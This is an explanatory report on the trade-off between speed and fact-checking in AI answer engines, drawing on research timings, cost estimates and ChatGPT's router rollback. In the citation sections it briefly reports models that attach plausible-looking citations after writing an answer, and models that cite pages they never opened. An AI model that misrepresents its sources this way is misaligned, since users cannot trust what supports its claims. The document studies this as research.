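# Competitive pressure to trade verification for speed in AI answer engines

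## What answer engines are and where speed presses on checking

An answer engine searches for sources and writes a direct answer to a question asked in ordinary language. Older search engines return a list of links and leave the reading to the user, while an answer engine returns a few sentences or paragraphs with links to web pages that should support them. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026), a paper on how to measure answer engines, bases its definition on this combination of written text and cited sources. Well-known examples are ChatGPT with search, Perplexity, and two Google Search features, AI Overviews, which shows summaries with the ordinary results, and AI Mode, which handles longer questions with several parts. Cai and Sophia reported for Reuters in May 2026 that AI Overviews had 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode about 1 billion.

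Each engine uses a language model, a program that has learned to produce text from a very large body of writing. That writing ends at a date called the model's knowledge cutoff. For anything later, the engine depends on retrieval, which means finding and selecting the pages it will answer from while the user waits. Engineers call the user's wait "latency" and measure it either to the first word on the screen or to the complete answer. Verification means the checks an engine makes on a claim before the user sees it. Nearly every check adds latency, and every check uses computation that the provider pays for.

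News is a small but growing part of what people ask. About 10% of Americans now get news from chatbots at least sometimes, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), and about half of the adults who do said they had seen information they believed was inaccurate.

### One question, from typing to reply

On 3 January 2026 United States forces raided Caracas and captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. A little before 9 am Eastern time that day, WIRED asked the free default versions of ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, as well as Perplexity, why the US had invaded the country and captured its leader. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes the results at length. ChatGPT's answer included the words "That didn't happen." Perplexity's answer attributed any "sensational claims" to misinformation or hypothetical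 scenarios. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, published the same day, noted that Claude and Google did not make the mistake.

An answer engine's software first determines whether to search. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on these systems, represents this choice as a variable that equals 1 if the engine searches and 0 if it answers from the model alone. Live search takes resources and adds lag, according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article from the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. Providers therefore use automatic routing to select which questions get a search, and they do not disclose how the routing works. WIRED had blamed the wrong answers on the knowledge cutoff. When the Tow Center put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, ChatGPT searched this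 time and answered correctly. OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that the routing had failed. Perplexity's spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, told WIRED that his company's error occurred because the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and used less computation on it.

If those accounts are right, both engines cut back at the one step that later steps could not make up for. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from same-day BBC reports. Switching search off lowered accuracy from 89–97% to 51–61%.

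When an answer engine searches, it first rewrites the question. ChatGPT typically turns a question into one or more targeted queries and may send more specific ones after the first results, according to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. Google calls its version query fan-out. A question about a lawn full of weeds, for example, might produce separate searches for herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention. Rewriting is an early chance to check the user's assumptions. A query for "why the US invaded Venezuela" carries the user's assumption into the search, but one for "Maduro whereabouts" could turn up evidence against it.

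The number of such queries an engine sends depends heavily on the product setting. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, recorded the data that ChatGPT's servers sent to the browser between March and July 2026. The fast setting, GPT-5.5 Instant, averaged 1.45 queries per answer and began a second round of searching in only 3.8% of runs. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a reasoning model (one that spends extra time and computation before answering), averaged 11.8 queries over 3.2 rounds. The two settings answered different sets of questions, so the comparison is rough. On simple factual questions, the kind people mostly ask about a breaking event, even the reasoning model began a second round in just 10.8% of runs. Jiang and colleagues also did not establish that the extra searching found better pages.

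Retrieval then returns more pages than the answer will use. In the same traces, GPT-5.5 Instant had about 23 main candidate pages for each answer and cited 6.5. The engine ranks the candidates and passes only the top of the list to the language model. This step matters because every page that ChatGPT cites is one its own search retrieved, as *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) found. In that paper's experiments, changing the order of the sources also changed which ones the model chose. Checking at this stage would mean establishing whether a page concerns the right event, how old it is, and whether pages that agree are independent reports or copies of the same one.

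Most errors about fresh news seem to start at this stage. Suzgun and colleagues traced over 70% of the wrong answers in their audit to finding no relevant content or using a wrong source. When a chatbot had the right page, it almost always took the right answer from it. In one case, a BBC Hindi article reported that Indian sailors made up 7% of the world's merchant mariners. The chatbot retrieved an English-language industry page that put the share at 10 to 12%, and answered 10%. More careful drafting would not have helped, since the answer was consistent with the page the chatbot had retrieved.

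The language model then drafts the answer. A provider could check the draft by having a second model compare each sentence with the source text, or by holding back any claim that rests on a single page. It could also have the engine abstain, which means declining to answer or saying that the facts are not yet established. Abstaining would have been defensible at 9 am on 3 January. ChatGPT and Perplexity instead treated a true statement in the user's question as a false premise (a wrong assumption built into a question).

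Google abstains on a larger scale, by leaving the summary off the page. In its May 2024 blog post *AI Overviews*, Google said it aims not to show Overviews for hard news topics, "where freshness and factuality are important". In March 2025 it also described changes that limit Overviews on searches with little good material available. The analytics firm NewzDash found Overviews on 5.4% of breaking-news searches and 60.5% of health searches, which fits the policy (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google AI Overviews Show Less Often For Breaking News*, 2026). Google loses little by abstaining because the user still gets a page of links at the usual speed, whereas a chatbot that declines to answer may leave the user with nothing.

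Citation comes next, and in some products it overlaps with the writing. Google's *AI features and your website* explains that its models identify more supporting pages "while responses are being generated", so a link in the finished answer need not be a page that the text came from. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) adds that a link can fail to support the statement beside it. An analysis reported by Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, put the share of unsupported claims in AI Overviews at one in nine. Checking a citation means opening the page and seeing whether it contains the claim. OpenAI's help page advises users to do this themselves, which shifts the work and the time it takes from the company to the reader.

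The last step is display. Most chatbots stream their answers, showing the first words while the model is still producing the rest. Streaming shortens the wait for the first word but makes checking harder. OpenAI warns in its developer guide, *Streaming API responses*, that partial text may be harder to evaluate, and notes that the moderation scores a developer can request arrive only after the full output is ready. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes the choice between two filtering modes in *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026). In the default mode, the filter scans each chunk of text before the user sees it, which adds some delay. In the other mode, the text appears at once while the scan runs in the background, and if the filter finds a problem, it blocks only the text that follows. These filters look for inappropriate content rather than factual errors,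 but a fact check on a streamed answer would involve the same choice.

Once a user has read a wrong claim, it is too late for verification and only correction is possible. ChatGPT gave the Tow Center the right answer on 5 January, but this did not correct the error for a person who had asked on the morning of the 3rd and closed the window.

### Three races that run on different clocks

People who worry that AI companies are "racing" may mean any of three contests, and each puts pressure on a different kind of checking.

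One race is to answer each query fastest, and it is measured in seconds. In May 2025 Google's *AI in Search* advertised AI Overviews as delivering "the fastest AI responses in the industry". This race affects every step described above, because a second search, a comparison of the draft with its source, or a scan before display makes the user wait longer.

Another is the race to cover a new event soonest, measured in minutes or hours from when it happens. Perplexity advertises "real-time answers to any question", and the other large providers promote live search in similar terms. This race can conflict with the first. On 3 January, a live search would have delayed ChatGPT's reply by some seconds but let it cover the raid hours sooner. The risk to accuracy here is that an answer engine will rely on thin early reports before anyone has confirmed them.

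Companies also compete over months to release products first, which leaves less time for testing before launch. In a February 2023 promotional video, Google's chatbot Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004, and Alphabet's shares fell nearly 8%, according to *A robot’s $100 billion error* (Bove, 2023). In May 2024, within weeks of launching AI Overviews in the US, Google had to explain summaries that used satire to answer how many rocks a person should eat and forum jokes to recommend glue for keeping cheese on pizza.

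Bove described companies throwing out a "slow and cautious strategy" after ChatGPT's success, and both episodes fit that description. But they are poor evidence about checking in the seconds before a reply. The summary about rocks linked to its actual source, a satirical piece that a geology software company had republished, so a citation check would have passed it. Google also said it had tested the feature extensively before launch. Longer testing might have exposed the weakness, but it would not by itself have added checks to each answer.

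### How far the newsroom comparison goes

Journalists have had to balance speed against checking for much longer than answer engines have, so their experience is the obvious place to look for evidence, and much of it should apply to answer engines. Newsrooms and answer engines both make claims about events while the facts are still coming in. They can improve a claim by waiting, but may lose their audience to a competitor that doesn't wait. Their readers see the finished text and very little of the checking behind it. Answer engines also draw on newsrooms' pages, so they can repeat a newspaper's hasty error even if they have done their own part carefully.

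The comparison between news scoops and engine answers is weakest on what outsiders can see. A scoop is a story published before any rival has it, and because it is public, rival editors can compare publication times and point out any mistakes. An engine's answer goes to one person. The contrast between ChatGPT and Claude on the morning of the raid came to light because a journalist put the same question to several engines. Someone who relies on one provider, a habit economists call single-homing, can't make that comparison.

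Asking the same engine again is a poor substitute for seeing the original answer. Jiang and colleagues ran each of 80 questions 20 times. With GPT-5.5 Instant, 44.5% of the candidate pages for a question appeared in only one of the 20 runs, and fewer than 8% appeared in 14 or more. Two people who ask the same question may therefore get answers based on largely different pages. Screenshots make some private answers public, as they did with the rocks and the glue, but Google complained that many of those in circulation were fakes. An outsider who fails to reproduce an answer cannot easily tell a fake from an ordinary change between runs.

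This privacy could weaken or strengthen the pressure to answer quickly. If nobody can see which engine covered an event first, the reward for being first shrinks, which removes some of the reason to hurry. But the penalty for being wrong also shrinks, while every user still notices the wait. Which effect is larger depends on what audiences can observe, and economists have modelled this for news.

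The cost of checking also differs. An editor who spends an hour confirming a story does it once for all its readers. When an engine writes a fresh answer for each user, its operator has to pay for the check each time, unless the engine stores and reuses the result.

### What the reader has to decide

The question is whether answer engines check less than they would without competition on speed, and what would make them check more. Counting wrong answers cannot settle the first part, because a provider with no rivals would still pay for computation and have impatient users, so it might also skip some searches. In the Maduro answers, routing that saves time and money probably explains ChatGPT's error, and Perplexity's explanation of its own error concerns rationing computation, but neither explanation establishes that pressure from rivals led the companies to save as much as they did. Better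 evidence would show checks disappearing as competitors got faster, or a provider withholding a check it could afford because users might leave during the wait.

The choice of remedy depends on what limits checking. If providers check less because they compete on speed, a standard that binds all of them could help, because none would lose users to the others by slowing down. If the main obstacle is the price of computation, cheaper checks would do more. If an engine cannot find the right page, extra time will help only if the engine uses it to search differently.

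## Working out what each check costs in time and money

Researchers have timed checks that take anywhere from a few hundredths of a second to 25 minutes, and the slow ones do not reliably catch the most errors. Most of these timings come from research systems rather than commercial engines, so they are better for comparing checks than for predicting the wait in any particular product.

### Searching more and reading more

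An engine that hasn't found the right page can search again. The model reads the first results, writes another query, and repeats until it has an answer or reaches a limit. Lin, Liew and colleagues (2026), in *W&D*, varied that limit for GPT-5 on 100 questions from BrowseComp, a test of facts that are hard to find on the web. Without searching, GPT-5 got 8% right. With one search or page visit per round, it got 44% right with a limit of 10 rounds, 60% with 50, 70% with 150 and 67% with 300. A setting that scored 66% took an average of 1,522.6 seconds (about 25 minutes) and cost roughly a dollar per question.

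News questions rarely need that much work, but the diminishing returns probably apply to them too. How an engine chooses its searches also affects both accuracy and time. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) compares three versions of a search agent, a program in which the model plans its own searches. The version that followed a single line of inquiry reached 58.3% accuracy in 238 seconds. Pursuing several competing guesses on every question raised accuracy to 63.3% and the time to 312 seconds. A version that branched out only when the evidence seemed to call for it reached 66.7% in 294 seconds.

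A second search can catch a missing or outdated page, but it is much less likely to correct a wrong assumption, because models tend to search for evidence that supports their assumptions. In the tests reported in *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), more than half of the queries came from the model's own guesses rather than from leads in the pages it had found, and the agents often failed to use a page that contained the answer.

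Long searches can also make citations less reliable. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150 and had a language model judge whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. The share of citations that did fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts when combining many pages. The test used long research reports, so the drop may be smaller for a three-sentence news answer.

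Reading pages in full is a separate expense. Search results include short extracts, called snippets, but to read the rest an engine has to fetch the page and process all its text. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) found that snippets made up 66–85% of the text agents worked from, and opened pages only 2–16%. Opening the page can reveal a date or a qualification that the snippet left out.

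Checking source passages before answering need not add much time. *EvidenT* (2026) describes an assistant for company documents in which the model first copies out the relevant passages and ordinary software confirms that they match the documents. The average response time rose from about 10 seconds to about 12. The copying took about as long as a normal answer, but the model then wrote its answer quickly because it had much less text to work from.

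Extra pages can lower a model's accuracy, though. In *SealQA*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) hid one helpful document among misleading ones. When they increased the number of misleading documents from 12 to 30, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 24.0% to 3.9%, while the stronger GPT-4.1 mini's fell only from 32.7% to 29.5%.

### Reasoning for longer

A reasoning model takes longer because it writes out intermediate steps. This helps with errors that a person could find by rereading, such as a faulty calculation or two dates that can't both be right, but it does little when the model lacks a fact it needs. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 models on factual questions without access to search. OpenAI's o4-mini produced more than eight times as much reasoning at the highest setting as at the lowest,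 but its accuracy barely changed. Several models gave more wrong answers when they reasoned for longer, mainly because they attempted questions they had previously declined.

Zhao and colleagues explain this with an argument from information theory. If the answer to a question is an arbitrary fact, such as a birthday, it can't be deduced from the question. Further reasoning only reprocesses what the model already contains, so it cannot add information about the answer.

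Search can supply missing information, but longer reasoning may not help the model choose between conflicting pages. On the hardest questions in *SealQA*, which the researchers wrote so that searches would return misleading or unhelpful results, OpenAI's o3 scored 11.7% at low reasoning effort, 17.1% at medium and 14.4% at high.

### Checking the draft claim by claim

In the most thorough check, software splits the finished draft into separate factual claims, searches for evidence on each, and asks a model whether the evidence supports it. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for an established version of this method. An answer of 14 sentences needed 14 model calls to extract 23 claims, then 23 searches and 23 more model calls to judge the claims. The whole process took about 100 seconds.

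Their own model extracts and judges claims in one pass and is 6.6 times faster overall, which cuts the wait to around 15 seconds but loses some quality. Using evidence it gathered sentence by sentence, it gave the same verdict as the slow method on 66% of claims, gave a different verdict on 17.6%, and missed 15%.

An engine can save more time by comparing the draft only with pages it has already retrieved. *Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a small specialised model that checks an answer against 24,000 tokens of source text (a token is a word or part of a word) in 63 milliseconds. On long documents, it caught 55% of the unsupported content the researchers had planted in the answers. This kind of check finds statements the engine added without evidence, but not mistakes in the evidence itself. It would have passed the wrong figure for Indian sailors in the audit by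 Suzgun and colleagues, because the retrieved page supported it.

Some systems estimate whether a claim is true from a model's internal signals, without retrieving evidence. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) proposes one such method, which takes about 0.06 seconds per claim. It relies on what the model learned in training, so it is of little use for checking this morning's news.

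The money needed for checking is easier to estimate than the time. *DEER* (2025), a test of research agents, includes an automatic claim checker that cost $0.95 per 1,000 claims and was right 77.0% of the time. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026) reports spending $15.19 on 2,708 checks of medical claims, or about 0.56 cents each. At those prices, checking a 23-claim answer costs between 2 and 13 cents, and a three-claim reply between 0.3 and 1.7 cents. These amounts are small for one answer, but checking a billion 23-claim answers would cost between $22 million and $129 million.

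Those prices should fall. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics had dropped by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. If this continues, cost will limit checking much less than it does now, and the time users wait will matter relatively more.

Confirming that each cited page exists costs very little. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that 3–13% of the web addresses cited by ten commercial models and research agents had probably never existed. The paper's remedy is 83 lines of code that request each address and look up failures in a web archive. When GPT-5.1 used this tool, its share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. Each request usually takes well under a second, and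 software can send all the requests at once, so delay is a poor explanation for why providers don't already do this.

### Comparing sources and declining to answer

To compare sources, an engine needs at least two pages that report the same fact independently. In an example from Lin and colleagues, an agent had to find the share of parliamentary seats that women held in Northern Africa in 2021. An agent making one call at a time took 22.25% from a data service, while an agent making several calls at once found the United Nations yearbook, which gave 24.3%. In another case, a page-reading tool failed to open a university's fee table and made up a figure. The single-call agent accepted it, but the other agent asked several times, got inconsistent figures, and searched again.

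Checking a claim against a second source takes at least one more search or page visit, and the engine must also decide whether the sources are independent. In the first hour after an event, there may be no second report to find, and the engine would then have to wait hours rather than seconds.

An engine can instead abstain. A refusal takes less time to write than an answer, so nearly all the time and money goes into deciding when to refuse. *HALT* (2026) describes an agent that lists the claims it must establish and stops searching once the evidence verifies them. Writing that list adds about 0.4 seconds per question. An engine could use the same list to abstain when some claims remain unverified.

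A model that abstains can avoid any kind of error, but it also withholds some answers that would have been right. Abstention also accounts for much of the apparent improvement from longer reasoning. Grok-3 mini was one of the few models in Zhao and colleagues' tests that made fewer errors when it reasoned for longer. On one set of questions, 93.1% of the errors it avoided became refusals, and the rest became correct answers.

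### Epoch AI's ratio, and a worked example

In mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, published an estimate of how much more time models usually take to answer more accurately, based on tests it had run that year. For each model, it recorded the average time per question and the share of correct answers on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), MATH Level 5 (hard competition problems) and OTIS Mock AIME (practice papers for an American mathematics contest). It kept only the models that were faster than every more accurate model, and fitted a line relating the logarithm of the error rate to the logarithm of the time.

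Halving the error rate was associated with 6.0 times the running time on GPQA Diamond, 2.8 times on the mock contest and 1.7 times on MATH Level 5. Epoch AI summarises this as roughly 2 to 6 times. The fitted trend lines match the data well, but each is based on only 8 to 12 models. Excluding OpenAI and Google models, which made up most of the sample, raised all three ratios, the highest being 8.9 on GPQA Diamond.

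Suppose an engine answers in 3 seconds and is wrong 8% of the time. If each halving of the error rate multiplies the answer time by *k*, an answer takes 3 × *kⁿ* seconds after *n* halvings. With *k* between 2 and 6, an answer takes 6 to 18 seconds at a 4% error rate and 12 to 108 seconds at 2%.

Each further halving of the error rate takes more time and prevents fewer errors. At the higher ratio, the first halving adds 15 seconds to every answer and prevents four errors per hundred questions. The second adds 90 seconds and prevents two, so users wait 12 times as long for each error prevented. At the lower ratio, they wait four times as long. A provider that stops well short of the accuracy it could reach is therefore not necessarily careless, especially if users dislike waiting.

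The example gives a sense of scale, but a news engine could behave quite differently. Epoch AI compared different models, each answering in a single call without search, whereas an answer engine's provider is deciding whether to add checks to one system. The test questions also contain what a solver needs, so more work can produce the answer, but no amount of work on a question will produce a casualty figure released an hour ago. Pham and colleagues found that o3, with search and at high effort, correctly answered 39.2% of difficult questions about facts that never change and 17.2% of those about facts that change within a year. In one audit of answers about current events, a fast model did better than a slower one.

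### Gaining accuracy without a longer wait

Providers can do some of the work before the user asks, for example by building a better search index, so that the first search finds the right page and a second isn't needed. *CLAIMGATE* (2026), a system that checks spoken legal and clinical claims, searches by meaning rather than by keyword. On 67 test claims, this put a correct passage in the top five results 92.5% of the time, against 50.7% for keyword search, and took 9 milliseconds. Reordering the results with another model made them worse. However, the index covered a fixed body of rules, and a news index would also have to add new pages within minutes.

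A provider can also check popular answers in advance. Singh, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures*, describe a method they developed at Apple. The engine stores vetted answers to common questions. When a new question closely resembles a stored one, the engine returns the vetted answer immediately. When the match is less certain, the engine replies as usual, and a second model then judges in the background whether the vetted answer would have answered the question. If so, the engine gives the vetted answer to the next person who asks that question.

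In simulations, the method increased the share of requests that received vetted answers by up to 3.9 times with no added delay. The simulations assumed a judge that made no mistakes, although Claude Opus 4.5 agreed with human reviewers on 99 of 100 sample pairs. Stored answers suit settled subjects better than news. For example, an answer about Nicolás Maduro's location, vetted on 2 January 2026, would have been wrong the next day.

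Checks that don't depend on one another can run at the same time, and splitting a draft into claims creates many of them. When Lin and colleagues let GPT-5 make three calls per round, it scored 68% in 904.2 seconds, compared with 66% in 1,522.6 seconds when it made one call at a time. The cost for 100 questions also fell, from $102.50 to $65.70, because the model reasoned once for every three calls. *CHART* (2026) likewise reports that parallel searching was more accurate and more efficient when each agent had a budget of about 25 searches.

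Faster chips and better software shorten every step. According to Epoch AI, a technique called speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few words and a large one confirms them together, can double the large model's speed without raising the price or lowering quality. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6 times over the past year, while computing power had grown 2.6 times. The 4.6 figure measures the total work that chips can do, so the growth makes checks more affordable, but users will see shorter waits or more checking only if providers use the gain that way.

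Finally, an engine can check an answer while it streams. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) presents a detector that labels each word as the model produces it, flags names and other specifics that are probably invented, and can stop the answer when the risk is high. The detector scored 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A far cheaper screen, from *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026), runs in under a millisecond but scores only about 0.58 on the same scale, so it is more useful for choosing which answers to send to a slower check. In one test, sending 10% of cases to an expensive checker preserved most of that checker's accuracy.

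A provider's investment in accuracy therefore doesn't show in its response time. Two engines may both reply in three seconds even though one relies on a costly index and vetted answers and the other skips its checks. A long wait may only mean that the engine is having trouble finding an answer. *DeepDive* (2025) found that when a model tried the same question several times, the answers that took fewer tool calls tended to be more accurate, probably because the model stopped early when it had good evidence. A rule setting a minimum response time would reward waiting, whether or not the engine used the time to check anything.

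### How a latency budget goes wrong

Engineers often set a latency budget, a maximum wait that they divide among the steps of producing an answer. Suppose an engine takes 10 seconds on average to write a draft, give or take 3, and 2 seconds to check it. If the limit is 12 seconds, the check fits only when the draft takes 10 seconds or less. If draft times are spread evenly around the average, the engine would skip the check on about half of all questions, probably including many of the harder ones.

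A user wouldn't know that a check had been skipped. ChatGPT gave no sign on the morning of the Caracas raid that it had not searched, and a partial check is even harder to notice. Liu and colleagues compared their checker with one that could read at most 8,000 tokens. The limited checker had to cut off the text in 95% of the long test cases and caught 6% of the planted errors, against 55% for theirs. Both would appear in a log as having checked the answer. Stopping their own checker halfway through its layers of computation doubled its speed but lowered its score on a separate test from 95.5% to 81.2%.

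A check also doesn't help if the engine ignores the result. In preliminary trials by Rao and colleagues, the small model GPT-5 nano called the link checker and then kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged.

Average times also hide the slow cases. *AgentR A Stateful and Recovery-Aware Software Architecture for LLM-based Auditable Workflows* (2026) gives timings for a system that searches for and scores research papers. Its first step took a median of 6.4 seconds, but the slowest of 14 runs took 23.6. Delays also build up when steps run in sequence. If one call in 20 is slow and an answer needs ten calls, the chance of at least one slow call is about 40%. A team that plans around the typical call will overrun its time budget far more often than it expected, and the checks at the end of the sequence are the easiest to drop.

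An engine can cite a page without spending any time reading it. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) counts how many of the links cited in research reports the systems had opened. Two OpenAI models opened 9–30% of them, depending on the model and the set of questions, and two Claude models opened 0.2–3.5%. The Claude figures may understate how much those models read, because encrypted search results can give them page text that researchers cannot see.

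In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) studied one language model and three search agents trained from it. On questions drawn from Wikipedia, roughly one citation in seven was unfaithful, meaning the model had written its answer first and then attached a passage that looked close enough. Training that rewarded correct answers did not reduce the problem.

For the leading commercial models that Onweller and colleagues tested, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims that cited them.

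## Estimating what delay costs a provider

A provider that adds a check pays for the computation and may also lose users who won't wait. That loss is harder to estimate because providers publish little from the delay tests they run on their users. The most informative public case is a change OpenAI made to ChatGPT in August 2025 and reversed for most users four months later.

### The rise and withdrawal of ChatGPT's router

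Before August 2025, ChatGPT users who wanted a reasoning model had to pick it themselves. GPT-5 came with a router, software that decides which model should answer each question. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* describes a fast model for most questions and a reasoning model for harder ones. The router chose between them based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools it needed, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on signals that included when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness.

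The router greatly increased the number of people using reasoning models. Willison (2025) quotes figures that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave within days of the launch. The share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month, had risen from 7% to 24%. Even with the router, about 93% of free users got only fast answers on a given day.

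On 11 December 2025 OpenAI removed the router, which switched models automatically, for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. These users then got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking from a menu. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) give the purpose as "to maximize choice". The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that a source familiar with the matter gave WIRED a different reason. The source said the router had hurt the number of daily active users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer a complex question. OpenAI told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience, and that it might bring the router back once the technology improved.

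### Whether the wait drove people away

The explanation is plausible, but it comes from a single unnamed source, and The Decoder gives no figure for the drop. At least three other explanations need ruling out.

OpenAI may have removed the router for free users to save money. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* treats the change as a saving that OpenAI expected few free users to notice. Reasoning models cost more to run, and the router had increased the number of free users reaching them at least sevenfold. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router at the time, which is consistent with a cost motive. But subscribers may also be more patient or ask harder questions, so their exemption doesn't establish that cost was the reason.

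Users also had other reasons to dislike the router. *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) describes people mourning older models, developers complaining of worse performance, and a general feeling of lost control. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suspected but could not confirm that the router sometimes sent parts of one question to different models, which would produce subtle contradictions. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reports that some users suspected OpenAI of steering expensive requests to cheaper models.

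These complaints explain the trouble at launch better than they explain the December withdrawal. OpenAI responded in August by restoring GPT-4o for paying users, fixing routing bugs and adding manual modes. The people who lost the router in December were also the least likely to have objected to it, since most users don't know ChatGPT contains several models. And users who complained that the router chose too weak a model were asking for more reasoning.

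Finally, OpenAI said its fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, scored better on safety tests than before. This mattered because the router had been sending users in distress to models designed for such conversations. The improvement may justify ending that routing, but it doesn't show that Instant could replace the slower Thinking model on hard questions. OpenAI said in its GPT-5.2 release note that Thinking was better at harder work.

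A smaller change a month later is stronger evidence that waiting matters. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened the thinking time of the Standard and Light settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking, saying it had "observed users prefer faster responses". On 3 February it cut Standard slightly again "based on testing". Dislike of the router can't explain these cuts, because they affected how long a reasoning model worked after it had been selected. But shorter thinking also saves computation, so cost remains a possible motive.

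The January update also shortened thinking time in the Extended setting by mistake, and OpenAI restored it on 4 February. For 25 days, people who had asked for longer thinking got less than before, and few could have noticed from the answers.

The router's withdrawal probably reduced searching for questions about news, since Jiang and colleagues saw a later Thinking model send far more queries than a later Instant model. The episode is weaker evidence about competition, because the count of daily users falls by the same amount whether a person who stops opening ChatGPT every day has moved to Gemini or is asking fewer questions.

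### What Google and Bing measured in 2009

Search companies have measured the effect of delay more directly. Brutlag (2009), in *Speed Matters for Google Web Search*, reports experiments in which Google's servers delayed the results page for one group of users and not for a control group. According to Google Research's *Speed Matters*, delays of 100 to 400 milliseconds reduced searches per user by 0.2% to 0.6%, averaged over four or six weeks. glinden (2009), in *New Google study on speed in search*, points out that users would have had difficulty even noticing delays that short.

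The effect grew with exposure. WPO Stats' *Performance studies related to "2009"* reports that users with the 400-millisecond delay made 0.44% fewer searches in the first three weeks and 0.76% fewer in the next three. Scott's *Google Speed Experiment Reference* quotes Google as reporting that users who had experienced that delay for six weeks still made 0.21% fewer searches over the five weeks after it ended.

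Microsoft ran similar tests on Bing, and engineers from both companies presented their results together at a conference in June 2009, according to Web Performance's *Velocity conference business impact of performance* (2009). WPO Stats reports that Bing lost 2.8% of revenue with a one-second delay and 4.3% with a two-second delay. DBTA's *Experiments in Web Search Performance* reports that a one-second delay in the page postponed the user's next action by almost two seconds, so users also took longer to act once the page had arrived. An account of the talk on the blog stubbornella suggests that users' attention wanders during the wait and then has to be regained.

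People also often cite a much larger figure than these. glinden recalls a claim by Marissa Mayer, then at Google, that an accidental half-second delay had cut revenue by 20%, and *The Cost of Latency* repeats the figure as a 20% drop in traffic. In Google's controlled experiments, delays nearly as long changed the number of searches by less than 1%. That result measures searches rather than revenue or traffic, but it is safer for planning because it comes from controlled experiments.

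Neither set of results transfers easily to answer engines. A loss of 0.6% for a 0.4-second delay works out at 1.5% per second, and at that rate a one-minute wait would eliminate 90% of searches. People wait minutes for reasoning models, so the loss per second must shrink as delays grow. Bing's figures show a little of this, with a loss of 2.8 percentage points for the first second of delay and a further 1.5 for the next.

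Google also treated more searches as a sign of more satisfied users, other things being equal. With an answer engine, fewer questions could mean the first answer was good enough. The number of people who return each day is a better measure than the number of questions they ask, although someone who got a lasting answer also has less reason to return.

### Why people notice waits more than errors

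In August 2025 many ChatGPT users complained about quality, yet fewer than 1% of free users had chosen a reasoning model on a given day before the router arrived. Willison read Altman's figures as evidence that few people had ever used the menu to upgrade from GPT-4o. By September OpenAI was also hearing that GPT-5 Thinking's answers "can take longer than you'd like". It gave paying users a control for thinking time and made the default shorter for Plus subscribers.

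What users say they want differs from how they behave partly because those who protest about a model on social media are a small, expert fraction of those who use it. But one person could also sincerely want accuracy and still reward speed, because people notice a wait but not most errors. For example, a reader who asked about Indian sailors and got 10% instead of 7% would have had no reason to doubt the answer.

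Suppose a check cuts an engine's error rate from 8% to 4% and adds 3 seconds to each answer. A user who asks 100 questions waits an extra five minutes and avoids four errors. If that user notices only one error in ten, they have to ask 250 questions, and wait an extra twelve and a half minutes, to avoid one error they would have noticed.

A provider's experiments can have the same weakness. If OpenAI gives half its users a slower, more accurate setting and counts how many return, the count reflects the full delay but only the errors users noticed. Two of the signals it used to train the router, users' preferences and when they switch models, have the same problem. Measured correctness can reflect errors nobody noticed, provided OpenAI's tests include questions like the ones people ask. OpenAI says it sets default thinking times through experiments that balance answer quality against speed,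 so the result depends heavily on how it measures quality.

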